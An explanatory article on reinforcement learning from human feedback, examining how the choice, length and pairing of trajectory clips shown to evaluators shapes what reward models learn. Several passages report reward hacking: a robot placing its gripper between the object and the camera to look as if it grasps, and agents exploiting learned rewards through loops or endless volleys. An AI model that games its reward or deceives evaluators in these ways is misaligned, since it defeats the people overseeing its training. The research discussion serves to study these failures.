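# How the choice of trajectory excerpts shown to evaluators shapes what reward models learn

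## How selected clips become a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system towards a goal that is hard to write as a formula. People compare examples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns from their choices how to score behaviour, and the system then trains to earn high scores. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and video games, and it became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one part of the later training of language models, alongside training on problems whose answers a program can check. Companies still pay for human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of crowd workers.

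The second model, which scores behaviour, is the reward model. The evaluators are the people or AI judges who supply the comparisons, and they seldom see everything a system does. A simulated robot gathers experience much faster than anyone can watch it, and *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents that operate a computer now take hundreds of steps on some tasks. So evaluators see excerpts, and the procedure that picks them, random or not, is the selection rule. The reward model learns only from judgements of those excerpts and has to extrapolate to the rest of the system's behaviour.

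### States, actions and returns

Lambert introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room. The action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is a number that arrives at each step: 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions in each state, for instance "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise". One evening of temperatures and switchings makes a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one run, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that trajectory. (Many algorithms also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that they count for less.)

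*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of a Q-value as the expected return after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. Suppose the room gains one degree per step with the heater on and loses one with it off, the room is now at 65°F, and ten steps remain. With the heater on, the room reaches 68°F at the third step and stays in the band, so eight steps earn a reward and the Q-value is 8. With the heater off for one step and the policy followed afterwards, the room reaches 68°F two steps later, and the Q-value is 6. At 69°F both actions have a Q-value of 10, so the choice makes no difference. A state with a large gap between the actions' Q-values is called a critical state, and some selection rules target such states.

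### The loop

The thermostat's reward fits on one line, but a reward for a backflip is harder to write. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing one by hand, and that the resulting flip was much less elegant than the one a simulated robot learned from human comparisons.

The method behind the better flip comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which Lambert calls the "primary reference" and which remains the starting point of current practice. It works on clips, a clip being an excerpt made of consecutive steps of one trajectory. (The papers often say "segment".)

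The policy starts as an untrained neural network that moves more or less at random, and its runs form a pool of trajectories. A program draws pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from this pool and sends some of the pairs, called queries, to a human evaluator. It draws ten candidate pairs for every one it sends, and favors those on which three reward models, trained side by side, disagree. The evaluator watches both clips and marks the left or right one as better, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". Answers took three to five seconds on average. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards "can't tell" answers.

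The reward model, a network that assigns a number to every step, then learns to predict the answers collected so far. The policy trains by standard reinforcement learning to maximise the sum of those numbers, and its new behaviour is added to the pool from which clips are selected. These processes run in parallel, so the reward model always learns from clips of earlier versions of the policy.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human answers per task nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. Atari games needed 5,500 answers, with less success. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience. Nine hundred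 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes of footage, so the evaluator saw roughly 1% of what the robot did.

### From a choice to a number

The fitting step rests on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write R₁ for the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip 1, and R₂ for the same sum over clip 2. Such a sum over a clip alone is a partial return. The predicted chance that the evaluator prefers clip 1 is

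P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' points giving the chance that one beats the other. Training then lowers the following loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −[μ₁ log P(1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(2 preferred)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ represent the evaluator's answer. They are 1 and 0 if the evaluator chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if the evaluator chose clip 2, and one half each for a tie.

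For example, a reward model might predict 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the four steps of clip 1, so R₁ = 1.5, and its predictions for the four steps of clip 2 might add up to R₂ = 0.5. The difference is 1, so P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the evaluator chooses clip 1 and −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if the evaluator chooses clip 2, so choosing clip 2 leads to a larger correction to the model. Christiano and colleagues also allow for careless answers by assuming that 10% of answers are random. This changes 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 ≈ 0.71 and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, which limits how much one mistaken answer can change the model.

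The evaluator's answer applies to the clip as a whole. When clip 1 wins, the loss pushes up the predicted reward of all four steps equally, whichever of them the evaluator liked. The reward model can learn which step led to the choice only from other comparisons, where those steps appear alongside different ones.

The prediction also depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every step raises the total of each four-step clip by 40, so the prediction doesn't change. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. The missing constant is harmless if all runs last equally long. If an agent can end its run early, the constant determines whether the agent finishes quickly or prolongs the run, and comparing clips of equal length gives no information about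 the constant.

According to *SP3O* (2026), most of the literature assumes that evaluators compare clips by their partial returns, although people also weigh how good the situation is at the end of a clip. Christiano and colleagues tried to get evaluators to fit this assumption by telling them to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Atari games, they also told evaluators to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, even if one player had more lives left. DeepMind's 2017 summary of the same work instead describes the question as which clip best shows steps towards the goal. An evaluator who took that literally would give credit for a promising position in which nothing has happened yet, so the reward model would learn something different than it would under the original instructions.

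The formula is almost the same for language models. The evaluator compares two whole responses to one prompt, and the reward model gives each response a single score. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one model answers a question about who is president of South Africa with "Jacob Zuma", and another gives a longer answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa. The evaluator can read both in full, so there is little need to choose excerpts. That need returns when the model acts as an agent and its work runs to hundreds of steps.

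### Five choices in showing a clip

Showing an evaluator a clip involves choosing whose behaviour to sample, where the clip starts, how long it runs, what it is paired with, and which part of the state the evaluator can see.

Christiano and colleagues kept refilling the pool with clips from the current policy. When they instead gathered all the queries at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same events. Even when the pool is fresh, selection can miss the current policy's behaviour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that existing selection methods typically pick clips from outside the situations that the current policy visits. The pool can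 also contain invented behaviour. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) collected labels on hypothetical trajectories that a program had generated.

Where a clip starts can be enough to determine its label. The contractors were to treat an Atari agent's play as average if it had died before the first frame, but to consider the clip "definitely bad" if it might show even one frame of the agent dying. Starting the clip a fraction of a second earlier can therefore change its label from average to definitely bad, even though the agent made the same mistake.

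Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips for simulated robotics, which contained 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and 25-step clips for Atari. In their tests, the reward model learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used clips of three actions in its delivery task. Evaluators don't see what a clip's last action causes after the final frame, so those effects enter the comparison only if evaluators guess at them.

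Pairing matters because a label only records how one clip compares with another. An evaluator would prefer a clip of a robot stumbling to one of a robot falling over, but not to one of a robot walking. If the two clips begin in different states, the evaluator also has to separate what the agent did from the situation it started in. Christiano and colleagues generally accepted this difficulty because they did not assume that they could reset the system to a state of their choosing. The delivery experiment avoids it in some pairs by starting both clips in the same state. One stage of its data collection also uses pairs that can determine the missing constant.

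A reward model can hardly learn from evaluators what they cannot see. The standard reward for the simulated robots penalises large joint torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because torques are not visible on video. OpenAI describes a worse case, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

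What a reward model learns also depends on its input, which need not match what the evaluator sees. The Atari experiments blacked out the on-screen score because a network could have read the reward straight off it. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the effect of giving the reward model more information. It used votes from people who had tried out two AI-built websites for at least a minute. A reward model that received only the websites' code predicted those votes 68.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 70.2%, with the same standard Bradley-Terry loss, when the model also received a record of 30 actions on each site, such as clicks and typing, and what appeared on the screen. That gain was modest, but the effect on the trained policy was easier to see. Chi and colleagues trained one website-building model against a reward model that received only code and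 another against one that received only the interaction records. The second produced sites of comparable quality, with 35.7% less growth in code length and a build-failure rate 7.2 percentage points lower.

### Training a reward model and judging a policy

Excerpts can also be used without a reward model. Someone who has to approve a policy, or choose between two, can watch a policy summary, which is a small set of excerpts chosen to convey how the policy behaves overall. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, present policy summarization as a research problem, with search-and-rescue robots as their example. They argue that the right summary depends on the viewer's purpose, since an operator looking for a robot's blind spots needs different scenes from one choosing between robots. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim as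 giving an overview of a policy's strengths or weaknesses through a limited number of informative sequences.

The AI judge that Wan and colleagues built can be used both to train a computer-use agent and to measure it. It condenses each step of the agent's run into a few lines of text, opens single screenshots where the text leaves doubt, and returns a verdict. But a selection rule that works for training may not work for judging a policy, as the made-up trajectories of Reddy and colleagues show. In their navigation task, where simulated users supplied the labels, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent trained on it never entered one. Agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. The same clips would be worthless as a summary of a policy, because no policy had produced the behaviour they show.

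The reverse also fails, because a faithful summary of a competent policy consists mostly of competent behaviour, and pairs of such clips will often tie. Christiano and colleagues found ties informative only when they were not too common.

Part of the reason is that an evaluator judging a policy needs to know how often the moments in the clips occur, so Amir and colleagues want a summary to convey how likely each state is. This information is unnecessary for comparing two clips, because the policy will encounter such moments at their natural rate during training.

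The learner is also different. Designers can rerun and test the procedure by which a reward model generalises from clips, but they have to guess how a person watching a summary will generalise. In the simulations in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), viewers reconstructed a policy well only when the excerpts had been selected for the method of generalising they used, and the paper's human studies suggest that people use different methods in different contexts. The measure of success differs too. Experimenters judge a rule for choosing training clips by the return of the resulting policy, whereas Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, judged summaries by how well they helped people assess the agents' capabilities.

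A delivery robot might take 1,000 steps per run, 10 of which are road crossings. Policy A fails at 2% of crossings and policy B at 10%, but they behave alike on the pavement. An evaluator needs to see both successful and failed crossings to train a reward model, and it matters little which policy produced them. Choosing between A and B requires finding out how often each one fails, and the pavement steps that make up most of each run don't help with that.

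## Clip length and where a clip begins and ends

A clip leaves out what happened before and after it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with only a scrape. The scrape is the only damage shown in either clip, so the first clip has the higher sum of rewards. Most people would presumably still prefer the second. If the first clip ran for another second, it would include the crash, and the second clip would have the higher sum.

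### Partial return and regret

If evaluators compared partial returns, as reward models usually assume, they would prefer the car that is about to crash. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. The definition needs the value of a state, which is the return that the best possible policy would expect from that state onwards. When every action has a predictable effect,

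regret = value of start state − (partial return + value of end state)

The bracketed term is what an agent would earn if it acted as in the clip and then acted optimally. If the clip contains only optimal actions, this term equals the value of the start state and the regret is 0.

Suppose two delivery vans start in a state worth 5 and each spends 3 on fuel. The first van's clip ends near the destination, in a state worth 8, and the second's ends in a state worth 2. Both partial returns are −3, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip's regret is 5 − (−3 + 8) = 0, and the second's is 5 − (−3 + 2) = 6. If the formula uses negative regret instead of partial return, it gives the first clip a 99.8% chance of being preferred.

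When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret is instead the sum, over the steps of the clip, of the optimal value of each state minus the optimal Q-value of the action taken there. Under this definition, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins, but an evaluator who judges by partial return prefers the clip with the winning ticket.

### How people judged delivery routes

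Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on a ten-by-ten grid of roads. A van gained 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost 1 or 2 on each move, depending on the road surface, with small gains for coins and small losses for roadblocks. People recruited online learned these amounts as dollars, drove the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed anyone who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

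They then measured how well each account predicted held-out answers. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret had 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. The gap between the two accounts is modest, since these losses mean that partial return typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 54% and regret about 57%. A second test gives stronger evidence. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, answers still correlated with the change in state value from the start of each clip to its end, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. There would be no such correlation if people looked only at partial return.

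The choice of account also affected the learned rewards. When the researchers split the answers into small training sets of roughly 20 to 90, learning with regret led to near-optimal driving more often than learning with partial return. With about 180 answers or more, both always led to near-optimal driving, but partial return did so only with a second batch of pairs that the researchers had collected solely to improve its results. Without that batch, it did worse than driving at random. A wrong assumption about evaluators can therefore make the result depend heavily on which clips they see.

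Short clips can also hide which behaviour is best even if people do judge by partial return. Suppose an agent can leave a building at once for a penalty of 10, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step has a penalty of 4, for a total of 8, but worse if each has a penalty of 6, for a total of 12. Comparisons of one-step clips come out the same in both cases, because a single step of the detour always has a smaller penalty than the immediate exit. Two-step clips would distinguish the two cases, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a task with this problem for any fixed clip length. Their proof assumes evaluators who never err. If evaluators make more mistakes when two clips have similar partial returns, the rate of mistakes reveals how large the differences are. Judging by regret avoids the problem at any clip length, because the evaluator prefers the first step of the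 better route.

### What a reward model learns from the wrong assumption

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what a reward model that assumes partial return learns when people actually judge by regret. The model has no term for the end state, so it can fit people's choices only by adjusting the rewards for steps inside the clip. In the example of the two vans, it learns step rewards that add up to 0 for the van driving towards the destination and −6 for the van driving away from it, although both spent 3 on fuel.

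The model learns the optimal advantage, which is the Q-value of an action minus the value of the state, both under the best policy. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. If the model learns these numbers exactly, the mistake does not harm the final policy, because an agent that picks the action with the highest learned reward in every state behaves optimally without planning ahead. Knox and colleagues suggest that this explains why the partial-return assumption works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

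A real model only approximates these numbers, and some errors matter more than others. Suppose it assigns 0.1 instead of 0 to each of four steps that lead round a block. Every lap earns 0.4, so an agent that can keep driving earns more by circling than by delivering anything. Knox and colleagues found that using the learned advantage as a reward goes wrong only if the best action in some state has a learned advantage other than 0, and that the damage depends on how much an agent can earn from a loop.

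Another problem arises when the surroundings change. If a bridge closes, a reward for reaching the destination is still correct, but a model that has learned to reward the turn towards the bridge will keep rewarding that turn.

The same analysis applies to chatbots. In a multi-turn conversation, each reply is in effect a one-step clip, and standard training maximises the learned score of the next reply alone. If evaluators judge replies by partial return, this ignores the rest of the conversation, which is hard to justify. But if they choose the reply that will serve the whole conversation best, the learned score is an advantage, and maximising it one reply at a time is correct.

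### Evaluators with mistaken beliefs

The regret model can also fail, because it assumes that evaluators know what the best policy would achieve. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 per step. One clip shows two steps towards the treasure, and the other shows one step away from it, to the left edge of the grid. An evaluator who wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right prefers the second clip. A learning algorithm that uses the regret model and the correct map can fit this choice only with a reward function that favours being at the left edge.

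Marklund and Van Roy therefore propose a third account, the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the evaluator's own estimate of the end state's value, right or wrong. The learner fits two functions at once, one for what the evaluator wants and one for what the evaluator expects. In chess, evaluators may prefer clips in which a player captures the queen, but only because they expect the capture to lead to a win. The wish to win belongs in the first function and the expectation in the second. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation recovers the evaluator's goals if some reward function can express those goals and the evaluator prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula for choices between clips.

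The 2017 robotics experiments, which they also cite, are weak evidence that people take the future into account. The learned rewards seemed to anticipate later ones, but in the runs where this was reported, the 1,400 labels came from a program that compared true partial returns, not from people. The driving game Enduro is a better example. Christiano and colleagues report that human evaluators tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, even though they were told to judge only what they saw in the clip.

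The three accounts can all give different answers when clips start in different states. The table adds van C, which starts in a much better position than the two vans above, and assumes the evaluator's estimates are correct.

| Clip | Start value | End value | Partial return | Bootstrapped return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | −3 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 6 |
| C | 11 | 8 | −3 | 5 | 6 |

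Van C started in a better position than van A, but ended in an equally good one. An evaluator who judges the final position would call them a tie, while one who judges the driving would prefer A. Starting both clips in the same state removes this source of disagreement.

### Changing how people judge

Researchers can also keep the formula and try to get people to give preferences that fit it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways of doing this, again with a delivery van.

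The researchers first displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside the clip. With about 40 people per group, both displays moved answers significantly towards the number shown. This is only a proof of concept, since anyone who could compute these numbers would already have the reward function.

They then taught people to work out the numbers themselves, with ten people per group. Answers again moved towards whichever account people had learned. Yet reward models trained on the partial-return group's answers did worse than those trained on answers from untaught people, even though the partial-return group's answers fit the models' assumptions better. The paper attributes this to information that partial return cannot supply, such as the constant that determines whether an agent should end its run early.

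When people were trained on the delivery map and then judged clips from a spaceship game, only the partial-return training carried over. People trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating, so tiredness may explain why their training didn't. Even so, regret fitted the answers of untrained people better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained to use it. This supports the 2022 finding that people tend to judge clips by regret without being trained to.

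The simplest intervention was to reword the question. One group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and a control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" With nine people per group, only the wording about immediate outcomes had a significant effect, and it was small. In a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the van ended up. That question moved answers significantly towards regret, which they had not intended. All of these groups except the first were very small, and the significance tests compare individual answers, so we can learn little from them about how much people differ from one another.

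### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues chose their clip length by looking at how long evaluators took to answer. With very short clips, evaluators needed a while to understand the situation, so shortening the clips further saved little time. With longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly in line with clip length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips that still followed this second pattern.

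Their finding that longer clips help more per clip but less per frame is consistent with this. A longer clip gives the evaluator more context but still produces only one answer. Single frames worked so much worse on the robotics tasks that the researchers would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

It therefore matters what an experiment holds fixed. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning trade-offs between several objectives, fixed the number of queries at 300 per teacher and tried clips of 50, 35 and 1 steps. It still performed well with the shorter clips, and somewhat better with longer ones. But a teacher who compares 50-step clips sees fifty times as much behaviour as one who compares single steps, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of each frame.

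*SP3O* instead fixes the total number of steps that the evaluator watches and asks how best to divide them. It assumes that people judge a clip by its rewards plus a guess about what the current policy will earn afterwards. If N is the total number of steps, L the clip length, γ the discount factor and ν the largest possible error in the guess, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating the policy's value is at most

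(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

The first term grows with L, because longer clips are fewer and their total reward varies more. The second term shrinks with L, because the evaluator's guess concerns a more distant and more heavily discounted future, whereas with single-step clips the error in that guess counts in full.

For example, suppose γ = 0.95, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guess may be off by 5, and the confidence level is 95%. Returns then lie between 0 and 20. With 100,000 steps to watch, the bound is about 5.1 for single-step clips, 1.2 for 70-step clips and 1.7 for 200-step clips, and the best length is close to 70 steps. With only 10,000 steps to watch, the best length falls to about 45, because longer clips would leave the evaluator with too few of them.

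The experiments in *SP3O* show the same pattern. On a simulated running robot, the best clip length between 5 and 40 steps rose steadily as the researchers raised the step budget from a sixteenth of its usual size to twice its usual size. This result may not apply to reward models trained on human judgments, because SP3O trains a policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model, and a program using the true rewards made those comparisons. A program doesn't lose track of what happened in a long clip, so the experiments leave out one of the main drawbacks of long clips for human evaluators.

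### Showing whole trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue for showing evaluators entire runs instead of clips. When two runs begin in the same state and end in the same state, and actions have predictable effects, the start and end values cancel. Partial return and regret then rank the runs the same way, so it doesn't matter which one evaluators use. The researchers also had a practical motive, because they simulated the evaluators' answers and calculating regret in their tasks would have taken too much computation.

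However, a preference between whole runs provides little information about any single step. One of their tasks, controlling the insulin of a simulated diabetes patient, lasts 5,760 steps. An evaluator who prefers one such run to another doesn't indicate which doses made the difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this difficulty, known as credit assignment, caused the noise in their results. Good and bad decisions can also cancel out within a run, so that a dangerous dose isn't penalized because the rest of the run went well.

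Shorter clips narrow down which steps could explain an evaluator's preference, and they allow more comparisons for the same amount of viewing. An evaluator with 10,000 steps to watch can compare five pairs of 1,000-step runs or 100 pairs of 50-step clips. Even so, credit for individual steps remains unreliable. *PAWS* (2026) trained a model on 500 comparisons of 64-step clips, then used it to improve a policy on shorter and shorter stretches of behaviour. The success rate fell with each reduction in length, from 64 steps to 32, 16 and 8. The rank correlation between a trained policy's ordering of actions and an expert policy's was 0.22 when the trained policy had learned from whole segments, but only 0.05 when it had learned from single steps.

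Clips also take people less time to compare than whole trajectories. Using clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers, who had used whole trajectories, in less than ten times as much human time.

The advantage of clips seems to grow with the length of the run. In two of the three robot tasks in *SP3O*, the policy trained on clips did better per step as runs became longer, and in the third it stayed level. Methods that compared whole runs got worse in several cases, although one improved in one task. A language-model experiment tested training against toxicity by comparing either sentences or whole responses. With responses of up to 64 tokens, comparing sentences worked about as well as the better of two whole-response methods. When the limit rose to 256 tokens, the sentence method reduced toxicity faster and the other two reduced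 it more slowly. But toxicity is an easy case for clips, because a reader can usually recognise an insult without knowing how the response ends. The first half of a proof or a software repair is much harder to judge alone, since its worth depends on whether the second half works.

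## Which clips are sent for comparison

The 70 hours of experience used to train the 2017 backflip can be divided into 168,000 non-overlapping clips of 1.5 seconds. Those clips could form about 14 billion pairs, and a person compared 900 of them. Setting the clip length doesn't determine which 900 pairs to show. The choice of pairs determines which parts of the reward can be identified from the answers. If the assumptions about evaluators are wrong, it also affects what the model learns about those parts.

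### What all the comparisons together would reveal

If an evaluator compares every possible pair of whole runs many times and follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the choices determine every run's return up to an added constant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a short proof of this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The formula assigns a different probability to every difference in return, so the difference can be calculated from the probability. If the evaluator prefers run A to run B 73% of the time, A's return is 1 higher than B's. If the evaluator prefers B to C 88% of the time, B's return is 2 higher than C's. Returns of 3, 2 and 0 fit these answers, and so do 13, 12 and 10. The constant doesn't affect which policy earns the most, so the comparisons determine the best policy.

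The proof builds on a theorem by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, who also worked out what such data reveal about the rewards for single steps. Whole runs leave some freedom here. Suppose a designer adds 5 to the reward for entering a corridor and subtracts 5 from the reward for leaving it. Without discounting, this changes no return as long as every run that enters the corridor also leaves it. In general, comparisons of whole runs cannot distinguish a reward R from

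R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and Φ assigns a number to each state and gives all starting states the same number. The added terms cancel along the run, apart from a constant. Rewards for steps that no run can reach also remain undetermined.

Comparing clips of every length would remove nearly all of this freedom. Some of these comparisons would be between a single step and an empty clip, whose total reward is 0, so they would reveal the step's reward directly. They would also determine the constant that comparisons between clips of equal length cannot. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when clips have a minimum and a maximum length, as they do in practice.

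These results depend on the evaluator making mistakes at exactly the rate the formula predicts. An evaluator who never erred would always choose A over B and B over C, which would reveal the order of the three runs but not the gaps between them. The order isn't enough when actions have uncertain effects. For example, an agent choosing between a certain B and an even chance of A or C needs to know whether B is closer in value to A or to C.

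### What a subset leaves open

A real evaluator answers only a tiny fraction of the possible queries. The consequences of this are easiest to work out when the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as distance covered or energy used. This assumption is plausible, since the true rewards in the 2017 robotics tasks were second-degree polynomials of the reward model's inputs.

Write w for the list of weights and F₁ and F₂ for the feature totals of two clips. Their partial returns are w·F₁ and w·F₂, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. With x = F₁ − F₂, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

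P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))

Now change the weights from w to w + cv, where v is some direction and c is any number. The prediction for this pair depends on

(w + cv)·x = w·x + c(v·x)

It stays the same for every c exactly when v is orthogonal to x, i.e. v·x = 0. If v is orthogonal to the feature difference of every pair shown, w + cv fits the answers as well as w does for every c, so the data don't constrain w along v.

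The proof of the error bound in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) first bounds, in effect, the average of (error·x)² over the shown pairs, where "error" is the error in the fitted weights and x is the difference in features between the two clips in a pair. If the clips in every shown pair are the same along some direction, an error in that direction adds nothing to this average, so a small average is no evidence that the weights are right in that direction.

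Suppose a delivery robot's true reward is +1 per metre of progress, −0.5 per unit of energy and −10 per contact with a hazard. The evaluator compares 900 pairs of clips, and the two clips in each pair always show the same number of contacts. In most pairs neither clip shows a contact, and in a few both show one. The third entry of x is therefore always 0, so the comparisons don't constrain the weights in the direction (0, 0, 1). Contact weights of −10, 0 and +10 all fit the answers equally well.

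The weight that the model ends up with then depends on the training procedure. Christiano and colleagues used a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting, and in this linear example such a penalty would set the contact weight to 0. The robot may then face two routes of 10 metres each:

| Route | Energy | Contacts | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 6 | 1 | −3 | 7 |
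| Detour | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The policy takes the shortcut, and another million comparisons of the same kind would not change that, but a single comparison of the two routes would help. The model gives the shortcut an 88% chance of winning, whereas an evaluator with the true weights almost always picks the detour. That answer produces a large loss and pushes the contact weight down. But it mainly shows that a contact outweighs the 2 points of energy the shortcut saves. To find out by how much, the evaluator has to weigh contacts against larger benefits.

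Showing pairs that differ in contacts isn't always enough either. Suppose the clips in each pair differ in energy use only because the robot uses 4 units of energy to recover from each contact. The answers determine only the total penalty for a contact, which is 4 × 0.5 + 10 = 12. Weights of −3 per unit of energy and 0 per contact fit equally well, but a robot with those weights would ignore any hazard it could hit without using energy. Pairs that differ in energy but not in contacts would separate the two weights.

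A neural network has no single weight for contacts, so it may not score them as harmless. It extrapolates from its training clips, and the evaluator's answers do not determine how.

### When the choice of clips biases the reward

One might expect a reward model that learns mostly from crashes to end up with a distorted view of crashes. Under three conditions it does not:

1. For any two clips, the chance of each answer depends only on what the clips contain, and some setting of the reward model reproduces these chances exactly.
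2. The selection rule may use the content of the clips and the answers to earlier queries, but not the answer to the query it is selecting.
3. The rule keeps sending pairs that together leave no direction open that could affect the policy.

As the number of answers grows, the fitted reward then approaches the true one. For any single pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted chance of each answer equals the actual chance. The true reward predicts the actual chance for every pair, so it minimises the loss on all of them. Showing crashes more often gives crash pairs a larger share of the total loss, but the true reward still minimises that total. The reward model only has to estimate how bad a crash is, not how often crashes happen. When the number of answers is limited, the selection of clips still affects how precise the estimate is.

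The hazard example violates the coverage condition. If the first condition fails instead, no setting of the model fits every pair, so the best overall fit depends on which pairs are common.

For example, suppose that the true penalty for each contact is 2.5, but evaluators answer 10% of queries at random. They prefer a clip with one fewer contact 88% of the time and a clip with three fewer contacts 95% of the time. The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula does not account for random answers. If all the pairs differ by one contact, the fitted penalty is about 2. If they all differ by three, the 95% preference corresponds to a total penalty of about 3, or only 1 per contact. An even mixture gives about 1.3 per contact. If other comparisons have established that a shortcut with one contact adds 1.5 to the reward before the contact penalty, the policy avoids the shortcut after training on the one-contact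 pairs but takes it after training on either of the other two sets. Collecting more answers does not correct the error, because each set of pairs leads to a different wrong value.

A formula that accounts for the 10% of random answers, like the one Christiano and colleagues used, recovers the value of 2.5 from any of the three sets. But it corrects only that one known error, and the real error rate may differ from 10% or vary between clips. Lang and colleagues say the usual model of human choice is false in practice, and Skalse and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely ever to hold perfectly. People who judge by regret instead of partial return also violate them. So designers should expect the choice of clips to affect the learned reward somewhat, even with plenty of data.

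### Answers that never reach the model

Christiano and colleagues discarded the pairs that evaluators marked "can't tell". This violates the condition that selection must not depend on the answer, and it can bias the reward even if the formula describes evaluators perfectly.

Suppose 100 people watch the same pair of clips, and 70 would choose clip A and 30 clip B if they had to choose. The advantage of A is hard to see, so 50 of the 70 press "can't tell", while only 10 of the 30 do. With those answers discarded, the model receives 20 votes for each clip and learns that they are equally good. If half of each group had pressed the button instead, 35 votes for A and 15 for B would have remained, and A would still have 70% of the votes. Discarding "can't tell" answers therefore doesn't bias the estimate for a pair when pressing the button is unrelated to which clip the person would have chosen.

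Even then, it can reduce coverage. The 2017 instructions warned contractors to expect many "can't tells" in the pendulum task, where the pendulum was sometimes off the side of the screen. In the hazard example, if people can't make sense of clips that show a contact, the model might have no pairs that differ in contacts to train on, even though the selection rule chose many.

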